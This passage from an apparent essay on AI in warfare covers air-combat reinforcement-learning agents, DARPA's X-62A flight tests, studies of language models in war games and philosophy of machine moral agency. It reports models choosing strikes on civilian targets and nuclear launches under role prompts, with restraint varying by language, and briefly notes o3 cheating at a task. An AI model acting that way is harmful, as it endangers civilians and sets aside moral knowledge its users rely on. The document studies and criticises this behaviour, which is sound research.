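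Designers also decide how much an agent's own survival counts in its reward. In *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), an agent gains 200 points for a kill and loses 200 for being shot down, so trading its own aircraft for one enemy nets zero on those two events, and trading it for two nets 200 points. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 5 points for a crash or for being destroyed and 0.1 for each shot, so losing the aircraft carries the same penalty as firing fifty shots. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for training such agents, lets users weight many reward terms, including survival, which they can switch off with a weight of zero.

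Designers seem to treat crashes differently when people are on board. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software for jet trainers that loses 250 points for hitting the ground, as much as it could earn for a perfect flight. When its laser sensor detects a possible collision, the software prioritizes avoiding the ground over flying level.

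### Into a real aircraft

AlphaDogfight was the first step in a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution, which went on to fly learned agents in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. According to DARPA (2023), four teams flew their agents on it in the first tests, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if anything went wrong. Shield AI was one of those teams, and its *Autonomy for the World* describes fighter pilots and engineers shaping the training objectives and checking the agents' behaviour before flight.

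In September 2023, a learned agent flew an F-16 in a dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. The aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose engagements. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. That distance is four times the training limit and twenty times the distance of Falco's closest passes. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI followed all the training rules.

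This restraint came from rules that the programme's team added before the live dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* quotes the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, as saying that the earlier simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it. The team moved to real aircraft only once the agents were routinely safe in simulation. In the flights leading up to the dogfights, the pilots never had to take control from the AI. The Air Force has classified the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell how much the rules reduced the agents' fighting ability.

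Engineers can also put the rules outside the agent, as Arkin did with the ethical governor. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter placed between a reward-trained neural network and a simulated X-62A. The filter changes any command from the network that would lead to a collision or take the aircraft across a forbidden boundary.

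*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a similar system on the X-62A in September 2024, this time with a human pilot. As the aircraft nears a limit, the software blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller that keeps the aircraft safe. The system passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The tests were few, but they show that a constraint on the aircraft works much the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying. Ordinary F-16s already have a system that takes control from a human pilot who is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several lives.

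In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had typically relied on simulated sensor data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that every flight still carries a human safety pilot. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, which lets the pilot turn the AI's control on or off with a switch.

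This work feeds into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a planned fleet of more than a thousand uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. They will carry no safety pilot, and the Air Force may not want them to give much weight to their own survival. The defence analyst Peter Singer told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be useful as sacrificial lambs that absorb enemy fire to shield human pilots. Designing an aircraft this way would be a deliberate choice, and perhaps a humane one if it protects those pilots.

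### An empty sky

Each AlphaDogfight match had two aircraft and no civilians. An agent could shoot only at an armed enemy, so it could not break the rule of distinction, and proportionality never arose because there was nobody else to harm. Leaving civilians out was reasonable for a contest about flying skill, but it means that Falco's record contains no evidence about how it would treat them.

The agents' inputs had the same gap. PHANG-MAN received the position, speed, angle and movement of the two aircraft, along with its own fuel and controls. None of this could indicate that the other aircraft was an airliner or friendly, or that its pilot had bailed out and was parachuting down, when the law of war protects him. An agent trained on these inputs could not have learned to respond to such facts. The missing inputs are a more serious limitation than the missing penalties, because an agent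 that can't tell an airliner from a fighter can learn little from a penalty for shooting down airliners.

Tests in real aircraft have filled only part of the gap. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A flights had not yet included: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and any mission beyond air-to-air combat. The April 2026 flights added a real sensor, but the agent was still intercepting a known target in a planned test. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then DARPA's manager for the next phase, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of war.

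Designers could add airliners, damaged aircraft and surrendering pilots to the simulator, give the agents a way to detect them, and count how often each agent attacked one. The counts would be useful evidence about behaviour, particularly if the tests used situations the agents had not met in training, but they would not show why an agent held its fire.

The tournament provides just as little evidence about whether Banger would spare an airliner. But the Air Force has other evidence about him, including his more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, and can ask him what he would do and why.

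## Language models in command of simulated wars

Anyone can ask a language model what it would do and why, as the Air Force can ask a pilot, and get an answer in full sentences. When asked whether a pilot may bomb a hospital, a current model will usually explain distinction, proportionality and the protection of the wounded. None of the systems in the earlier cases could do that. For a planning tool or a weapon, the important question is whether the model acts on this knowledge.

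Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, which includes treaties, sermons and war-crimes judgments as well as Cold War strategy and thrillers. They then train it to behave as they prefer. In one common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Moral considerations therefore enter the training twice, first from the people who wrote the text and then from the raters and the company that instructs them.

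The war games below differ from Falco's training because nobody adjusts the model when it wins or loses. The model receives a prompt, a text that describes the situation and the goal, and replies with a decision, so the goal is more like an order than a reward.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that started much of this work. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and the models responded differently when the scenario changed. Those models are now old, but the comparison with experts is still valuable because the two larger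 war games that followed had no human players.

### Six countries and thirty options

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts Rivera's set-up to study targeting by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controls all six invented countries for 14 turns, starting after Oceana has launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. Every turn, each country chooses up to three actions without seeing the others' choices, and can also send messages. Software then summarises the consequences for the next turn. There are 90 simulations in total, with each model running ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

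The menu has 30 options. Half of them, such as peace talks, patrols and sanctions, involve no attack. The other half are strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets. The civilian targets are a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a residential city, and either a school or an airport (Drinkall's lists differ on the last one). The menu describes the strike on the refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm".

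Drinkall counts the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each simulation, and records a breach if at least one strike is on a civilian target. He also gives each type of civilian or dual-use target an assumed death toll, the average of three deadly attacks on similar targets between 2015 and 2024. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. He measures how much harm a model tolerates by averaging these values over the strikes it selects.

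| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | 16.7% | about a third | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Assumed deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Assumed deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

Across the three models, the average assumed toll rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Llama selected reliably more civilian strikes than Gemini, but GPT-4o's average was not statistically distinguishable from either. Civilian targeting did not clearly differ by region. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept.

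### What the breach rates count

Llama's breach rate of 66.7% is the share of simulations with at least one civilian strike, not the share of its decisions that attacked civilians. Each simulation has 84 sets of orders, from six countries with 14 turns each. If each set had a 1% chance of containing a civilian strike, independently of the others, 57% of simulations would contain a breach.

Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions. If they picked from the menu at random, about 42 of those would be civilian strikes. Llama averaged 3.47, roughly a twelfth as many, and Gemini far fewer, so the models did largely avoid these options. But doing better than chance is a low standard, since nobody would excuse a staff officer for ordering three attacks on refugee camps because random choices would have led to more.

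The strikes also came in clusters. Gemini's average of 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation comes from 27 strikes in just five of its 30 simulations. Llama's 104 strikes fell in 20 simulations. For both models, that is an average of about five strikes in each simulation that had any. The two models therefore differed mainly in how often any country attacked civilians at all. After a first attack, other countries may have retaliated, or the record of earlier attacks in the prompt may have made further ones seem normal.

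The rise in "harm tolerance" also needs careful interpretation, because the average excludes strikes on military targets and depends heavily on a few very deadly strikes. Nine strikes on power stations, at 10 deaths each, average 10, and adding one hospital strike raises the average to 30. On any one of the first four turns, 2.5% of simulations included a strike on a civilian target, compared with 25.3% on any one of the last five. This difference probably explains much of the rise in harm tolerance. The menu's descriptions also contain no death tolls, so the models were not comparing 16 deaths with 28.

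Each country's goals came from a written profile. Oceana sees military dominance as the clearest path to security and regards most diplomacy as stalling. Eastland acts from urgency and anger, while a third country, Nemoris, tries to mediate. The model is instructed to consider these objectives and to treat its decisions as having real consequences for human lives. The instructions don't mention the law of war, but no profile calls for attacks on civilians, and nothing on the menu suggests a military benefit from bombing a refugee camp. The profiles therefore explain why the models fought, but not why some of them chose civilian targets. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half its options are strikes.

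### Nuclear crises between two leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from the announced intention. Both sides move at the same time. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Eight are concessions, one returns all forces to their starting positions, 11 involve diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and ten are nuclear threats or attacks. The models see descriptions of these actions but not the numbers that rank them.

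| Highest level the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals or above | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| "Limited nuclear use" or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. Payne reports that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, and 76% reached threats of strategic attack. The 95% figure counts games with any action ranked at "limited nuclear use" or higher, including two that only threaten cities. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be somewhat lower, though still clearly high.

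The bottom row of the table is also easy to misread, because Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model takes a nuclear-level action, the software has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps more severe, and only the side that suffers the accident knows. At a 10% chance per action, if both sides stay at the nuclear level for ten turns, there is an 88% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

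GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of all-out war (bottom row), but it reached that outcome by accident both times. It had chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one game and a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Launching several nuclear strikes was still not a cautious choice in a crisis where actions could go further than intended. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate.

Even then, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and wrote that it was avoiding population centres. In another game, Gemini threatened to attack population centres. Payne takes GPT-5.2's language as a sign that its training still influenced its choice of targets after the training had stopped preventing it from using nuclear weapons.

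### Why no model conceded

The two sides made about 650 choices between them, and none was a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins outright. Conceding therefore tends to lose territory, and deaths don't affect the score. The briefings also discourage concessions. In one scenario, allies will defect if the leader backs down. In another, the leader learns that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that hesitation means annihilation. Gemini chose all-out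 war on the fourth turn of that scenario. A person who badly wanted to win might also have refused to concede, but there were no human players for comparison.

GPT-5.2's play changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it reached "limited nuclear use" in only 17% of cases and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. Payne thinks RLHF may have given it a high threshold for escalation that pressure can overcome, although he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

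The deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that he did not test the same scenarios with and without deadlines. The four scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, and two of them threatened the player with destruction. One of those two briefings mentions the nuclear taboo (the strong norm against using these weapons) but adds that "all options must be considered".

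### Single questions about real countries

Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking separate questions instead of running a game. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the US military. Their benchmark has 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation scenario asks what a real nuclear-armed country should do and offers five options, none of which counts as correct: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

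Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, producing about 380,000 responses across the whole benchmark. The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

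The answers were not very stable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some disagreements were small, such as four choices to threaten conventional force and one to use it, but a government that asked the same question twice might still get different advice. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often.

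Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This could be sensible strategy for a weaker state, though Jensen and colleagues say their design can't show whether it is. The models could also be imitating how their training text portrays North Korea.

### The same order in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether a change of language affects models' advice on a nuclear strike, though it should not affect whether killing a country's population is right. In his scenario, two countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only one of them, Alpha, has nuclear weapons. The prompt fixes the first nine rounds, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. If Alpha launches, it destroys its opponent and wins, with no possible retaliation. According to the instructions, Alpha's leaders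 expect the model "to WIN". Touchent deliberately left civilians, ethics and suffering out of the instructions.

Touchent varied how much Alpha needed the strike. In the "desperate" version, Alpha will lose unless it launches. In the "balanced" version, the two sides are level. In the "dominant" version, Alpha will win anyway, so launching would gain it almost nothing. He ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows launch rates for six of the nine models, with English first and Japanese second.

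| Model | Desperate | Balanced | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 97% | 88% → 97% | 79% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The other three, from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, launched at least 83% of the time in every version and language. Japanese therefore reduced launches only in some of the models that already launched less often in English. Switching from English could also increase launches. In the dominant version, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched 53% of the time in English and 100% in French.

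A poor translation could have caused such differences, so Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. In the dominant version, the model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and in 37% when reasoning in Japanese. With no instruction about reasoning, the launch rate for the English prompt had been 40%. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, an effect about as large as the difference between reasoning in English and in Japanese.

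The models' written reasoning differed too. In one Japanese answer, Claude Opus wrote that a nation that chooses genocide to win does not deserve victory. In the English runs of its dominant version, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning contained moral words such as "civilians" or "excessive", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent chose the word list after reading the answers and doesn't claim that the words caused the restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro also held back in Japanese, but without using moral language, because it judged the strike unnecessary.

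### Three explanations

A complete lack of moral restraint would not explain all of these results. It would fit the nuclear strikes in Payne's games and the near-universal launches by five of Touchent's models, but not the differences between experiments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 took part in both Touchent's experiment and the nuclear benchmark. GPT-5.2 launched in all of Touchent's English runs, whereas no model in the benchmark chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its escalation answers. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game.

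A more charitable explanation is that the models play the part the prompt gives them, as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without approving of murder. Payne's briefings reward boldness, and Touchent's requires victory. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified an escalation by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. The North Korean results also fit this explanation.

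This explanation fits Drinkall's results less well, because no country's role required an attack on a refugee camp. It also doesn't easily explain Touchent's results, because Alpha's adviser has the same job and the same order to win in both languages. A defender could reply that a model reasoning in Japanese plays a different character, drawn from a literature in which Hiroshima and Nagasaki feature prominently. That is possible, but it would mean that the user who set the role didn't know the choice of language was part of it.

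Even if the role explanation is right, it offers little comfort to an armed force. Military planning software would also receive a role, a goal and a list of options. If a model sets its moral knowledge aside whenever a prompt puts it in command of a war, its good answers to questions about the Geneva Conventions are not much of a safeguard. (METR found something similar when o3 correctly said that its cheating was not what the user had intended.)

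The remaining explanation is that the models have moral knowledge that stops guiding their decisions in some contexts. This best describes Claude Sonnet, which produced moral objections in one language and ignored the same considerations in another, and perhaps GPT-5.2, whose restraint disappeared in the deadline games. But "context" can explain almost any result after the fact. The explanation is useful only if researchers can predict which contexts weaken restraint, and so far the studies have found a few such contexts but no general rule.

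The idea that the models have no restraint at all seems the least plausible of the three. The other two are probably both partly true, in proportions that vary between models.

### A test that could separate them

Tests of language models could distinguish *moral performance* (giving acceptable answers) from *moral competence* (giving answers that depend on the morally relevant facts). A competent adviser's recommendation should change when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording does.

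Suppose a model has to decide whether to bomb an ammunition store inside a refugee camp. The camp is empty in half the runs and holds 3,000 people in the other half. When the camp is empty, every model bombs the store 80% of the time. The invented figures below show how often each kind of model would bomb it when people are there.

| | English game, told to win | Japanese game, told to win | English, presented as a real decision |
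|---|---|---|---|
| No moral restraint | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Plays the assigned role | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Moral knowledge yields to context | 80% | 20% | hard to predict |
| Moral competence | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last column is the hardest to test, because a model might not believe the decision is real. The comparison between full and empty camps is easier to test, but the war games did not include it. Touchent varied how useful the strike was, but not how many people it would kill. Drinkall's menu labelled every target, so his simulations could not show whether a model would notice an unlabelled camp. Testers could borrow Kilov and colleagues' 2025 method and mention the 3,000 refugees in the middle of a long intelligence report.

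Jensen and colleagues also advise repeating every question, shuffling the options, varying the countries and checking whether the list leaves out answers the model would otherwise give. That last check would have been useful for Drinkall's study, whose options included five ways to attack civilians.

Passing all of these tests would show that a model's choices depend on the right facts, although philosophers would still disagree about whether it acts for moral reasons. The result would also apply only to that model. Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these studies, and the findings may not apply to them. Results can differ sharply even between closely related models. In Touchent's balanced scenario in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time.

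## Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

Suppose two enemy soldiers are firing a mortar at a road full of refugees. A soldier on a nearby hill has a missile aimed at them, but a woman is leading a child past the mortar, so he waits. After eleven seconds the woman and child turn a corner, and he fires. Now suppose an autonomous weapon is there instead. Its software detects two civilians inside the blast radius, waits the same eleven seconds and launches the same missile. Both shots are lawful, and in both cases the mortar crew dies and the woman and child survive.

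If someone asks the soldier why he waited, he might answer that there was a child there. The weapon has only a log entry recording two civilians within the radius. (A language model could turn the entry into a sentence as good as the soldier's, but the war games gave some reason to doubt that such sentences guide what a model does.)

In a 2015 paper, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that there is something wrong with using an autonomous weapon even if it never chooses a wrong target. They wanted an objection that engineers could not remove by building better sensors, and preferably one that did not also apply to peaceful machines such as driverless cars.

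### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), sets out their opening argument like this:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

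Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on other moral philosophers for the claim that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a set of rules. John McDowell thought that any moral code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that general principles play no part in moral judgement, which always responds to the details of the case. A milder view is that people must already have judgement to apply a principle.

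Each exception added to a weapon's rules seems to require another. A weapon programmed never to fire with a civilian in the blast radius would not fire on a mortar that was about to hit fifty refugees if a child were near it. With an exception for saving a larger number of people, the weapon may kill the child to save two adults who could have taken cover.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser spend much less time on the claim that a machine needs a code, which they treat as fairly obvious, since robots follow step-by-step instructions. Danaher replies that machine learning could avoid the problem, because programmers can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of examples. He also mentions copying a human brain in software, though that technique is at a very early stage.

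His point about learning seems right. A trained network is a program whose steps are arithmetic, but those steps are no more a list of moral principles than the firing of a soldier's brain cells is. If McDowell is right, people judge well without following a complete code, and his argument gives no reason why a trained system could not do the same. A trained weapon may have learned the wrong lesson from its examples, but that would be a defect of that particular weapon, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that applied to every possible one.

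They accept that they could be mistaken about codes or about machines, but say that if they are right, their conclusion holds for all future machines too. Danaher finds it somewhat plausible that nobody can codify morality, but he wouldn't bet his life on it, and he notes that people who declare something impossible for AI tend to be proved wrong.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen defends developing these weapons. He thinks the debate misdescribes them, because he sees them as extensions of the people who use them rather than "killer robots" that need their own judgement. In his view, those people decide in advance what counts as surrender or how much damage is acceptable, and engineers must test whether the machine can carry out those decisions reliably.

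This is a sensible description of many weapons, but it makes the problem of codes harder to avoid. Judgements people make in advance and store in a machine are a kind of code, so if McDowell is right, one will eventually be wrong for the case at hand, with nobody there to notice. Riesen can answer that soldiers also misjudge cases, and that what matters is how often soldiers and machines each get them wrong.

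### The right shot without a reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish three ways a soldier can go wrong. He can get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a camera for a gun. He can weigh the facts badly, which they call a genuine moral mistake. Or he can judge well but carry out the decision badly, for example by firing a moment too late. They agree that machines might make far fewer mistakes about facts and timing.

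Danaher uses invented figures to show how awkward this is for them. A human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and easily confused, and picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier.

Their main reply is a further argument, which doesn't depend on whether morality is codifiable. It runs roughly as follows:

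1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes certain mental states.
3. Machines do not have those states.
4. So a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it always picks the right target.

The requirement about reasons comes from the just war tradition, which concerns when war is justified and how people may fight it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, trace it to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about the state of a soldier's will when he killed. On one common theory, acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief, such as wanting to protect the refugees and believing that the missile will do it. On another, the agent must take some fact to count in favour of the action. Skerker and colleagues think either probably requires consciousness.

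To show that reasons matter, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a sociopath who joins the army and cares nothing for human suffering, but follows every rule and never shoots the wrong person. They also imagine a racist who enlists to kill people he hates, but kills only lawful targets. Most readers will feel uneasy about both men. An army can't screen out every sociopath, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think it would be much worse to recruit sociopaths as a matter of policy, and deploying autonomous weapons would also be a matter of policy.

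Some of this unease may come from doubt that the sociopath will keep following the rules. A real sociopath with a rifle is dangerous because he may break them when nobody is watching. The example asks readers to assume that he never will, which is hard to believe fully while imagining him. Anyone who did believe it might still dislike him but have less reason to keep him out of the army. Similarly, it is reasonable to worry that the weapon on the hill will behave differently next time, but that is a worry about its future behaviour, not its lack of reasons.

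Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think there is a strong moral reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but they do not call for an absolute prohibition. They think other considerations could outweigh that reason, for example if the machine made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### Driverless cars and clever landmines

If it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies without acting for moral reasons, the same objection seems to apply to driverless cars, since a car's brakes might fail and leave it to hit either one pedestrian or five. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hope to exempt driverless cars from this objection. They say the case for these cars rests on better reactions and fewer mistakes about what is on the road, not on better moral judgement, whereas their objection concerns contexts in which a machine makes life-or-death decisions. They also admit that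 an objection to autonomous weapons could be sound even if it also counts against some peaceful machines.

So the objection applies to machines that choose whom to kill, whether or not they are weapons. It covers a car choosing between pedestrians, but not one that brakes for a cyclist. It also doesn't seem to cover a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that the objection covers far fewer weapons than the phrase "autonomous weapon system" does.

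They also remark that asking what the car should do may be as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and that asking what the programmers should have designed the car to do may be more precise. The same question can be asked about weapons. It is close to Riesen's proposal, and it directs attention to the reasons of people, who can certainly act for moral ones.

Suppose a landmine could tell soldiers from civilians and exploded only under soldiers. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that this mine faces a serious objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. They add that it would still be better in one respect, since it spares civilians. But the objection probably shouldn't carry much weight when comparing the two mines, because it arises only when a mine is made to spare civilians.

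### Agents without minds

The claim that machines lack the necessary mental states has critics. Some think moral agency requires much less than Purves, Jenkins and Strawser suppose.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a definition of moral agency that requires neither feelings nor free will. A system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. The definition is practical because people could identify a program as the source of some harm, then correct or remove it, without first settling whether it has a mind. But it doesn't distinguish a soldier's reason for acting from an entry in a weapon's log, and it would make many weapons that use machine learning moral agents simply because they can adapt and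 do harm.

Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, requires more. She begins with a chess program, which picks out the relevant facts about the board and chooses moves that serve its goal. Its programmers can't predict its moves, and it plays far better than they do, so she thinks it makes little sense to say that they choose the moves. She calls the program an agent, but not a moral one. To be a moral agent in the *functional* sense, a system must also apply the right norm because it has processed the relevant facts as morally relevant, a condition much like Wallach and Allen's functional morality.

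Misselhorn places such a machine between two figures in Kant's ethics: a merchant who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business, and a person who does what is right because it is right. The weapon on the hill differs from the merchant in that it waited because it detected civilians, not because waiting saved fuel. But unlike the second person, it has no will and had no inclination to overcome. Misselhorn agrees with Moor that machines fall short of full moral agency, which she ties to consciousness, intentionality and the capacity for critical reflection.

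On her account, functional agency also depends on people. She imagines a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen as help. The last surviving human, by contrast, would still be a moral agent.

This account fits the paired case quite well because it explains why the weapon seems to have done something better than a landmine does, and why the soldier's act still seems different. It doesn't follow that the weapon should be allowed to kill. Misselhorn herself thinks that nobody should delegate such decisions to machines, because functional moral agents can't be responsible for what they do.

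Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, holds that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous enough to be responsible for its actions, but need not be conscious. Gudmunsen argues that people are competent at telling who is a moral agent even though they cannot tell whether anyone else is conscious, so consciousness can't be one of the things they are looking for.

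One objection is that people do seem to know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have a condition that is very hard to check. People recognised gold for thousands of years without knowing about the atoms that make it gold. Gudmunsen replies by limiting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain, but this answers the first objection better than the second.

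Gudmunsen still doesn't think any existing machine qualifies as a moral agent. Artificial systems normally fail because they cannot both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous. A machine that gets moral questions right usually does so by deferring to people's moral views. The weapon on the hill waited because somebody else had decided that civilians matter, so even on this fairly generous theory, only the soldier is a moral agent. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising route to an artificial moral agent would be to let one evolve instead of designing it, but an army would have good reasons not to want a weapon that had developed its own values.

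### Would it have to feel anything?

Carissa Véliz takes the opposite view to Gudmunsen on consciousness and calls algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It would pull its hand off a hot stove but feel no pain. Véliz argues that a moral agent has to feel moved by moral reasons. She thinks it needs some sense of what pain and pleasure are to have any basis for caring about what it does to others, though it need not have felt every kind of pain.

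Her view is intuitively quite plausible. The soldier knows what a blast would do to the child partly because he has been hurt and frightened himself. For a being that had never felt anything, "pain" would be connected to many other words, including "bad" and "avoid", but it is hard to see why any of them would matter to it.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the most detailed recent reply. Semler divides moral agency into four abilities and argues that each is possible without experience:

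- **Acting intentionally.** Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker pen to write with, without feeling anything in particular.
- **Having moral concepts.** A being without feelings could know that creatures in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes behaviour. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain is like from the inside.
- **Responding to moral reasons.** It could detect an injury, count it against an action and change its plan accordingly. People often do the right thing without any strong feeling, and sometimes against their feelings.
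- **Understanding morality.** It could explain why an act was wrong and apply the explanation to a new case.

Semler argues that people already understand things far beyond their own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand why causing it is wrong. Someone who has only been sad shouldn't claim to understand depression on that basis, so first-hand feeling may contribute less to understanding than it seems to.

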